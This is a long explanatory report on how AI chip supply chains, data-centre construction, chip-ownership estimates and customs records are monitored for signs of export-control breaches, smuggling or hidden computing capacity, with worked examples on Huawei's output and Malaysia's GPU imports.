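# Monitoring AI Chip Supply Chains and Data-Centre Construction for Warning Signs

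## What is being watched, and what would count as a warning sign?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. Buyers install the chips by the thousand in AI data centres, which are groups of nearby buildings that house the chips with their power supply and cooling. Outsiders can follow part of the build-up because few companies can make the chips and most of the data centres are large and need a great deal of electricity. Governments, companies, researchers and journalists count chips, trace shipments and photograph building sites. Some want to enforce export controls, the laws that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods to certain countries or users. Others want to know who is gaining computing capacity, how fast, and whether they are doing it openly.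 Most of the activity they look at is ordinary commerce, which makes it hard to identify the activity that isn't.

### Why computing capacity matters to states

Computing capacity limits who can train and run advanced models. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the same work would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. The computation that goes into the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A rival that copies an algorithm or steals data still has to buy, ship, house and power a hundred thousand chips.

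The official American worry is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, justified its 2023 restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by China's use of critical technologies to modernise its armed forces. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has a longer list of concerns: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Computing capacity could support all of these. The same chips also run shops and search engines, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that export controls affect benign uses along with military ones. They also want to know where the chips are because rival states might one day agree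 to limits on AI, and neither would hold back unless it could check that the other was complying.

### The units

Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts a batch of 60 older Nvidia A100 chips as only 19 H100e.

A data centre's power can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone, while facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and losses. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre, so ten of these Nvidia racks need a little over 1 megawatt (MW) of IT power. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI's Colossus data centre was receiving 150 MW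 from the grid, which is a facility figure. Dividing a facility figure by the power of one rack overestimates the number of chips.

### The path of a chip

Nvidia and AMD design their processors but own no factories to make them, so they send the finished designs to a manufacturer. This stage leaves a legal record of the designer's name, its location, and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The manufacturer has this information, and BIS increasingly demands it too.

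The next step is fabrication, in which a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest foundry for advanced chips. Its order book records who ordered how many wafers, but hardly anyone outside the company sees it. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a BIS rule, now requires foundries and packaging firms that want to export certain advanced logic chips to presume that these are controlled data-centre chips. A notice by BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on an approved designer, an approved packaging firm or an authorised designer. Companies apply to BIS to join the approved lists, so the agency learns who is designing what.

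An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, and their sales records are a second way to estimate how many AI chips someone can finish. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the December 2024 rule that extended export licensing to this memory.

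A packaging firm then joins the processor and memory on a common base. This is the first stage at which finished units can be counted, and the packager knows the number. BIS allows some foundries and approved packagers to attest to the finished chip's characteristics, which leaves a signed statement on file.

After packaging, the chips pass through many more companies. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus mount them in servers and racks, and keep purchase orders, invoices and serial numbers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip covered by US law stays covered inside a foreign-made server. Distributors, resellers and cloud companies buy the servers and move them across borders, which creates customs declarations and shipping papers that customs officers can read in full and outsiders in part. But a seller knows its own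 customer and may not know who that customer sells to. All the cases of diversion (sending goods to a user or country other than the declared one) that Epoch AI had found by April 2026 involved middlemen.

Satellites can spot large AI data centres partly because AI racks give off so much heat in so little space that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what an analyst can pick out at a resolution of 50 centimetres: a very large flat-roofed hall, substations, backup generators in even rows, and cooling towers with big circular fans. Local permits and utility announcements provide further evidence. The images don't show the chips or identify who is using them. The method also works best for big sites, because a data centre below roughly 50 to 100 MW may occupy an existing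 building in a city and have no distinctive outline.

### What US law forbids

The United States began controlling exports of advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022, with China as the main target, and tightened the rules in October 2023. It issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 but never enforced it. In April 2025 it extended licensing to the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits, and lifted that restriction in July. The policy loosened again in January 2026, when BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review.

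The rule on remote access has been in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters already needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for buyers that have a US headquarters or parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the new destinations, with an exception for preapproved parties. The larger change is that exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to a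 TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators who already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Chips that run only commercial recommender systems are exempt. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

The threshold is under one per cent of what it took to train Grok 4. At their rated 700 watts each, 750 H100s draw about half a megawatt, far too little to detect from orbit, so enforcement will have to rely on customer records. The total amount of computing at stake may still be large. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. That figure comes third-hand, through Nikkei Asia,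 and is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

### Four kinds of warning sign

Whether something is a warning sign depends on what rule or promise it might breach. Until November 2026, a Malaysian data centre could generally rent thousands of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company lawfully. Although the building has not changed, the same contract may now need a licence.

The best-documented warning sign is that chips are going to a forbidden user. US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates the shipments at around 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. These are allegations, and prosecutors state outright in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. As specific evidence, though, they could point to the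 front company's lack of capacity to store or use the servers it was ordering.

Computing capacity hidden from a rival or in breach of an agreement is the most serious possibility and the one with the least evidence behind it. No treaty on AI computing exists, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose two states agree that no powerful new model goes into wide use before it has passed tests for help with weapons of mass destruction. One of them declares three data centres, opens them to inspection, and runs an untested model in a fourth. Baker and colleagues treat the search for such hidden data centres as a separate verification task. They include large collections of chips scattered over many places, which would be harder to find than one big building. Their scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips over several months.

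A build-up can also be faster or larger than its owner has announced or the authorities have permitted. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but by April 2025 aerial photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the surplus. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The most likely explanation is that xAI was in a hurry, since the utility did not expect to deliver a second 150 MW until that autumn. Even so, an observer who knew only the permits would have badly underestimated the power on site.

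Finally, a site's features may not fit its stated purpose. FAS's rule of thumb is that a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data centre. If an owner registers a building as a warehouse but images show a new substation, forty generators in rows and a bank of chillers, the mismatch is a warning sign worth investigating. There may be an innocent explanation, because a cold store needs chillers and a factory needs a substation.

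This field easily produces false alarms, meaning signals that point to wrongdoing or concealment where there is none. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati data-centre builder, announced that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. Satellite images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion around August. FAS attributes the gap to optimism or publicity, but allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Builders also scale back their plans, as the developer Crusoe did when it cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to perhaps three or four. If honest builders routinely miss their own dates and sizes, a miss is very weak evidence of dishonesty. The value of any sign also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among all the cases examined. When hidden data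 centres are very rare, even a good test will mostly flag innocent sites.

### Who watches, and with what powers

BIS has the widest legal powers. It can refuse a licence, demand records, and put a foreign company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Under the November rule, exporters who use the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five new countries must report every month, listing the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. If a data centre's operator will not say who its customers are, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping, so much of the checking falls to the companies that profit from the sale. Customs officers can demand a declaration and open a crate, but only at their own border.

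Chip makers can impose terms on their customers and have information that governments lack. Nvidia can send staff to check that a large order is where it should be, and one $120 million order by a Chinese broker was big enough to trigger such a visit. But a chip maker has no power to search, and it has a commercial interest in making further sales.

Intelligence services also use human sources, intercepted communications and computer hacking. Baker and colleagues count this among the few methods that a state could use without the other side's consent. But third parties can seldom check the findings, which makes them awkward evidence in a dispute between governments.

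Everyone else can only observe and ask questions. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements to track large American sites, and publishes its method. Journalists have got closest to the black market. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips in China and spoke to 25 of them; the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Both depended on sellers being willing to talk, which is less surprising given that reselling these chips is legal inside China. Commercial firms supply much of the underlying data. Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell satellite images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of the data-centre industry that outsiders cannot inspect.

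## How many AI chips are made, and can they all be traced to an owner?

A material balance compares the number of AI chips made with the number held by known owners to find how many are unaccounted for. Nobody outside the industry has an exact figure for either number, but Epoch AI has published estimates of both, derived mostly from financial data, and researchers who study AI agreements now use these estimates as a material balance.

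### Counting chips from revenue

Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, but listed companies have to publish revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing hardware, splits it between chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. If Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter from a model that sold for $30,000, it would have sold a million of them. Google doesn't sell its TPUs in the same way, so Epoch AI uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google.

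Price is the least certain part of estimating chip counts from spending, because large buyers negotiate and many orders cover whole racks with networking included. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Abilene, Texas. At the prices Epoch AI considers typical, that many chips would cost about $20 billion. The larger sum may have included buildings or a later expansion. An analyst who knew only the $40 billion total and the typical price would have estimated about twice as many chips.

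Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals for its estimates, and in most, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The estimates are least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips and most reliable for Nvidia's, because Nvidia has disclosed shipments of its two main recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell.

### Checking the count against components

A second route is to follow the handful of companies on which AI chip production depends. TSMC dominates both fabrication and advanced packaging, and only three companies matter for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Further upstream, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

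Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue for each manufacturing process, packaging capacity from reports of wafers per month, and memory supply from suppliers' disclosures and market shares. It then shifts estimated chip sales back in time to allow for manufacturing and calculates how much of each component those chips would have used. If the chips estimated to have been sold in one quarter needed more memory than the world had produced, the sales estimate would have to be wrong. An estimate that fits within the supply could still be too high or too low, because the same suppliers serve other customers.

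States that reached an agreement could replace these estimates with real counts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored data centre, and halting production at any factory where inspectors cannot do this. They think this is technically feasible today because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret, though they do not address the legal and commercial obstacles. The tracking would cover only chips made after the agreement took effect, so for the millions already sold, inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, searches and a material balance.

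### Subtracting the known owners

The largest owners of AI chips are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, five American companies that run enormous data centres and are often called hyperscalers. Together they hold over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

None of these companies publishes an inventory of its chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data therefore starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half divides. They attribute about 19% of Nvidia's total 2024 revenue to Microsoft, for instance, which equals 21% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI compares these shares with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share from 11%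 to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% the portion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was building AI data centres as fast as it could. Epoch AI also assumes that the hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less per chip than other buyers, so they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

Epoch AI bases its estimates for two other owners on their data centres. It derives xAI's holdings, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, from the capacity of the company's two Memphis sites. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024, and has updated the power figure every quarter since. Epoch AI uses these disclosures to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. Both estimates are closer to a real inventory than those for the hyperscalers, because they start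 from installed equipment rather than a share of Nvidia's sales.

### The 4.5 million left over

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have an identified owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for".

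The numbers are given in "chips", but they only make sense as H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also gives Chinese companies just over 5%, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million (5.5%). Anyone searching for the missing million H100e would be looking for about 400,000 physical chips if they were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or about 1.7 million if they were in the mix that Huawei is making in 2026.

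Most of the 4.5 million can be explained. The Chinese part is included only because Epoch AI hasn't divided it between companies. The rest includes dozens of smaller cloud providers, national laboratories, firms that buy their own hardware, and projects backed by governments outside the United States, which made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100e. The 3.36 million may still include CoreWeave, which Epoch AI now lists separately. If so, nearly a quarter of it belongs to a company that reports its capacity to shareholders every three months.

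The estimate that a million H100e are unaccounted for is a judgement, and the data support it only weakly. A 10% error in the total would be 2 million H100e, twice the amount thought to be missing, and errors of that size are quite likely. For Google's TPUs alone, Epoch AI's interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a range of 1.4 million.

How much an error in the total changes the remainder depends on how the analyst counted the owners' chips. If inspectors had visited every hyperscaler and counted 15.7 million H100e, a total that was 10% too high would add the full 2 million to the remainder. But Epoch AI mostly calculates hyperscalers' holdings as a share of sales, so the same error would raise their holdings too, and the remainder would grow by only about 450,000. This makes the result look more stable than it is, because when holdings are a fixed share of sales, the remainder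 is too. If a warehouse of chips had disappeared, the remainder would be about the same, and only an independent count of installed chips would reveal the loss.

The total is also growing quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e. The figure of 20 million for the end of 2025 came out in April, and the increase is about what the industry shipped in a single quarter. Voronoi's *Ranked* shows Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of sales, which implies an industry total of about 4.5 million. Newer results in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from October and November 2026, show that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million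 H100e in 2026. Added to the chips sold earlier, that would bring the total above 43 million, even without other makers' output for the year. A 10% error in that total would be about as large as the whole industry's shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

### What a remainder can and cannot prove

A gap between chips sold and chips found has several innocent explanations. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start running. At the sales rate of late 2025, a one-month delay would leave about 1.5 million H100e in transit or in storage. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that have worn out or been retired, though it thinks these are few compared with recent sales.

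A small gap between the number of chips made and the number traced to an owner also proves little, since smuggled chips can have a recorded owner. Epoch AI counts Chinese companies' official purchases separately from smuggled chips, for which its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It believes most of these passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they would appear in records as ordinary sales. Comparing worldwide production with recorded ownership doesn't distinguish them from an honest cloud provider's purchases in the same category.

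Ownership data also doesn't show who is using the chips or where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented capacity as the cloud company's, not the customer's, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's total. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million H100e, or about 3 million. About four-fifths of the capacity with an identified owner therefore had no confirmed address in the public data. A wider search would locate more of it, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

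Chips missing from the production count are a further problem, because comparing chips made with chips traced to owners can't reveal the loss of uncounted chips. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which are far fewer than Google's, and those of smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

The balance is more useful for setting rough limits. Koopmanschap and Barten use the unaccounted-for million as an approximate upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Given the errors above, 2 or 3 million would be a safer limit, but even that rules out a secret stock as large as Google's. Epoch AI similarly reasons that smuggling is unlikely to have supplied the millions of chips China would need to match the American hyperscalers.

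Comparing chips ordered with chips installed works better on a small scale. The allegation against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, concerns a gap of tens of thousands between the Nvidia chips it ordered and those in its data centres. For one company, an investigator can check the orders against invoices and count the chips in the racks. In a worldwide count, a gap of that size would be far smaller than the rounding in the total.

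### The TSMC dies inside Huawei's chips

The most damaging failure of production accounting so far happened at the foundry TSMC. In 2024, US rules should have stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre-class wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

The proof came from a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI processor of 2025. In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip and examine the silicon inside. The features on a die (a single piece of silicon) can show which factory made it. The 910C's logic dies were made by TSMC, and its memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix.

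In its production estimates, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei had completed about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. Each contains two logic dies, and about a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, so Huawei would have needed roughly 1.5 million dies for this model alone. Many of them reportedly came from TSMC, though China's leading foundry, SMIC, made some. Huawei therefore probably used high hundreds of thousands of TSMC dies, or more than a million, in the 910C, and it may have put others into the older 910B.

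A teardown is strong evidence because a false invoice can't change what is on the silicon. But it comes late, because an investigator needs a finished chip. By the time one was available, TSMC had made the dies, its customer had taken delivery, and Huawei had packaged them. Huawei used up much of its stock of foreign parts during 2025. The discovery couldn't recover the dies, but it could inform later rules and investigations.

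A material balance would not have revealed the problem any sooner. TSMC had a paying customer for every wafer, so its production and deliveries would have matched even though the customer's name was wrong. In 2025, BIS addressed this weakness by imposing a presumption that makes foundries establish what a chip is as well as who ordered it.

### Estimating what Huawei can make

Huawei's output is harder to estimate than Nvidia's because Epoch AI has no comparable revenue figures to divide by a price. For past sales, Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates and press reports. For 2026, it bases its estimate on how many chips Huawei could equip with memory, the component in shortest supply.

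Epoch AI's calculation starts with the roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, at 16 gigabytes each, that Chinese companies bought before US controls on this memory took effect. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of this stockpile, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the roughly 122 million gigabytes that Huawei used for the chips it made in late 2024 and 2025, including losses from packaging failures. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei is also thought to have smuggled in HBM during 2025, which would have left more of the stockpile unused and raises the estimate to 430,000.

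This calculation is also a material balance and has the same weakness. If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the number of leftover chips would fall from 280,000 to about 150,000.

Epoch AI adds the other sources of memory to reach its median estimate for 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
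| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e), up from an estimated 800,000 chips in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

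The parts of the estimate vary greatly in quality. For smuggled memory, Epoch AI treats any monthly revenue above the normal level at two Samsung distributors as illegal sales and converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. The domestic HBM estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

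Analysts can also estimate output from the number of wafers processed for logic dies, but they need to know the yield, the proportion of dies that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone-chip dies of 137 square millimetres are good, but with the same density of defects, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would be. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies, which are 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the 950's, which are about 400. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies. An outsider who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed could still misjudge the number of working chips by a factor of two or more.

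Huawei's output for 2026 could therefore be 240,000 chips, about a million, or 1.5 million, depending on whether an analyst counts only chips with Chinese HBM, those with Chinese memory of any kind, or all of them. The comparison with Nvidia varies much less. The median estimate puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's computing output for the year, and the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals reach only 6%.

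The same accounting could also reveal an unknown source of supply. If teardowns and sales showed that Huawei had shipped 500,000 more 950DTs than expected, it would have needed at least 48 million extra gigabytes of HBM, worth about $720 million at Epoch AI's price. The extra HBM could have been smuggled, though smuggling on that scale should be visible in some distributor's accounts. Or CXMT could have improved its yield faster than analysts expected, which would be legal and hard to confirm from outside China.

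## What do customs and shipping records reveal?

Customs declarations can help show where chips are, which counts of chips made and owned don't. An exporter has to state a destination every time goods cross a border. Governments publish monthly trade statistics compiled from these declarations, and commercial data firms sell records of individual shipments. In 2025 journalists used the statistics to suggest that Malaysia had become a route for getting restricted chips into China. Investigators have used shipment records to name companies that appear to have sent restricted chips to China.

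### Two kinds of record

Monthly trade statistics give the value of goods traded between two countries, by product code. Almost every country uses the Harmonized System (HS), an international list in which the first four digits of a code stand for a broad heading and further digits for narrower types of product. The figures come out quickly. Taiwan's finance ministry announced the exports for August 2026 on 9 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026). Malaysia takes about 20 days, and the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *External Trade Statistics, Jan 2021* (2026) describes the newest month as preliminary. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes similar monthly tables, which give a dollar value for each country but don't name companies.

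Each shipment record covers one consignment and typically names the sender and recipient, describes the goods in the sender's own words, and gives a date and declared value. Some records add the quantity, weight or airline. Firms such as ImportGenius collect the records and sell access. Coverage depends on which governments release their declarations, and the published investigations of AI chips rely heavily on records from Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

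These records can appear within a few months of a shipment. In late May 2025 All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, described six consignments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. The latest was from that March. A Vietnamese electronics firm sent 8 A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October to ELB International in Hong Kong, which a press article identified as a subsidiary of a listed manufacturer in Suzhou. Other consignments went by air from Malaysia to a company in Chengdu. A freight forwarder sent them, so the records do not show who supplied the chips.

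The investigators drew stronger conclusions than these records support. One Malaysian label read "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but GeForce is Nvidia's gaming range and doesn't include the H100. They suspected a deliberate disguise, but a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely, since a smuggler trying to hide an H100 would be unlikely to write its name on the form. They also suggested that the chips might serve a Huawei computing centre, mainly because the buyer's address was in Chengdu's high-tech zone.

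### What product codes hide

Nvidia classifies its complete AI servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Taiwan's International Trade Administration publishes data only by four-digit heading, so its figures for 8471 combine AI servers with tablets and cheap laptops, and its figures for 8473 combine AI accelerators with other computer parts.

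Even a perfect customs code would give a shipment's value rather than the number of chips. The Wire China reports that Hao Global, a company run by a trader in Texas, bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. A baseboard connects up to eight GPUs, so a declaration of 60 units could cover 480 chips at $22,500 each. Nvidia's newer chips cost about $50,000 each at the prices Epoch AI considers typical for the Abilene order. At these two prices, $2.74 billion would buy about 122,000 or 55,000 chips. If the shipment consisted of laptops, it would contain no AI chips. Prices also change over time, and Taiwan's finance ministry attributed its record exports in August 2026 partly to higher electronics prices.

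Two countries sometimes record the same trade differently. Since July 2021, Taiwan has classified imports by the country that made them instead of the country that sent them, according to a note in CENS's *Taiwan Machinery* (2025). A Chinese-made part that travels from Malaysia to Taiwan may count as an export to Taiwan in Malaysia's figures and as an import from China in Taiwan's. This difference in bookkeeping could be mistaken for diversion.

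### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

In the best-known use of trade statistics, an X user called @kakashiii111 posted monthly figures for Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan, citing Taiwanese trade data. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported these as $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. They total $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* gives a similar figure of $3.6 billion for the first quarter, though it may have used the same data.

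Reports of Taiwan's computer-system exports to Malaysia in March 2025 differ. Tom's Hardware put them at $1.87 billion, up 366% on the year, which implies about $400 million in March 2024. TrendForce, citing the International Trade Administration, put them at $2.4 billion, up from $161 million. If computer systems include GPUs, the $1.96 billion of GPUs could fit within TrendForce's total but not Tom's Hardware's. The GPUs can't have been mainly loose cards classified as computer parts, because Taiwan sent Malaysia only $61 million of parts that month. Most of the "GPUs" were therefore probably complete servers.

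Neither Tom's Hardware nor TrendForce gives the product code used for the GPU series, so readers can't check the $2.74 billion against Taiwan's statistics. The official figures that TrendForce cites do support the broader claim that shipments rose steeply.

TrendForce also relays a comparison between Malaysia's imports from February to April, $5.33 billion, and the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia expected for the quarter. The imports equal about an eighth of that revenue. But the customs value of a server includes memory, other processors and the assembler's margin, so Nvidia would have received less than $5.33 billion.

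Large percentage increases were also common at the time. Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and data-processing units to the United States rose roughly eighteenfold, from $0.6 billion in June 2023 to $10.7 billion in June 2025, according to Voronoi's *Taiwan’s Exports to the U.S. Surpass China in Q2 2025*. Malaysia's GPU imports in April 2025 were about 35 times their level two years earlier, but had grown from a much lower base.

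### Smuggling, stockpiling or new data centres?

Some chips certainly went on to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in a Florida case told the court that a scheme had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Even at $30,000 each, a high price for an older chip, they would be worth $12 million, or 0.2% of Malaysia's imports from January to April. The gap alleged at Megaspeed is much larger. If 20,000 chips were missing from its Malaysian data centres, they would be worth $1 billion at $50,000 each. Trade statistics can neither confirm nor rule out a loss of that size.

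*2025年1-3月臺灣出口情勢分析* (2025), a Taiwanese briefing on first-quarter exports, attributes March's record total partly to customers who hurried to import before American tariffs. But those tariffs don't apply to servers that stay in Malaysian data centres, so among shipments to Malaysia, the motive would apply only to equipment that factories there planned to assemble or use in goods for the United States.

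A more relevant deadline was 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. The rule would have limited Malaysia's access to chips, so buyers there had good reason to take delivery in March or April. Malaysia's total imports then fell by 10.1% between May and June, or nearly 13 billion ringgit (about $3 billion at the time), according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. This is consistent with the end of a rush to buy chips, but the figure covers all goods, and Malaysia's exports also fell that month.

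Malaysia was also building data centres quickly and was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. At $50,000 per chip, $6.45 billion would buy about 129,000 chips. In racks of 72 that each draw over 100 kW, they would need at least 180 MW of IT power. An investigator could use permits, utility records and satellite images to compare that requirement with the new capacity at Malaysian sites. If the sites had far too little power, smuggling or storage would be much more likely. Enough power would make local installation plausible but would not prove that the chips were there.

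Chips that stay in Malaysia can still serve Chinese users. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on servers with Nvidia chips and take the models home. The Economist quotes a lawyer who says Chinese companies can obtain restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. Neither practice requires a second customs declaration, so the import figures would not change.

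More recent statistics cover broader groups of goods. In November 2025, Taiwan's exports to the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, which includes Malaysia, grew by 31.5%, while its exports to all destinations grew by 56%, according to 聯合新聞網's *去年出口逾6,000億美元 上月年增率上看45%*. In the first two months of 2026, exports to ASEAN grew by 47.5% and total exports by 44.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026). Southeast Asia as a whole did not stand out, and exports to the United States grew faster than those to ASEAN in both periods, but a regional total can hide a jump in one country.

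Malaysia's trade has kept growing. In October 2026 its exports were up 61.1% on the year and its imports 54.4%, according to 蕃新聞's *馬來西亞10月出口年增61.1%，貿易順差倍增至418億令吉* (2026). In September its exports to Taiwan reached a record 21.45 billion ringgit, up 175%, with electronics among the main causes. Its imports of intermediate goods grew by 70% that month because factories and other buyers wanted more parts for machinery and equipment, according to 蕃新聞's *馬來西亞出口首破2,000億令吉，對台灣出口年增175%* (2026).

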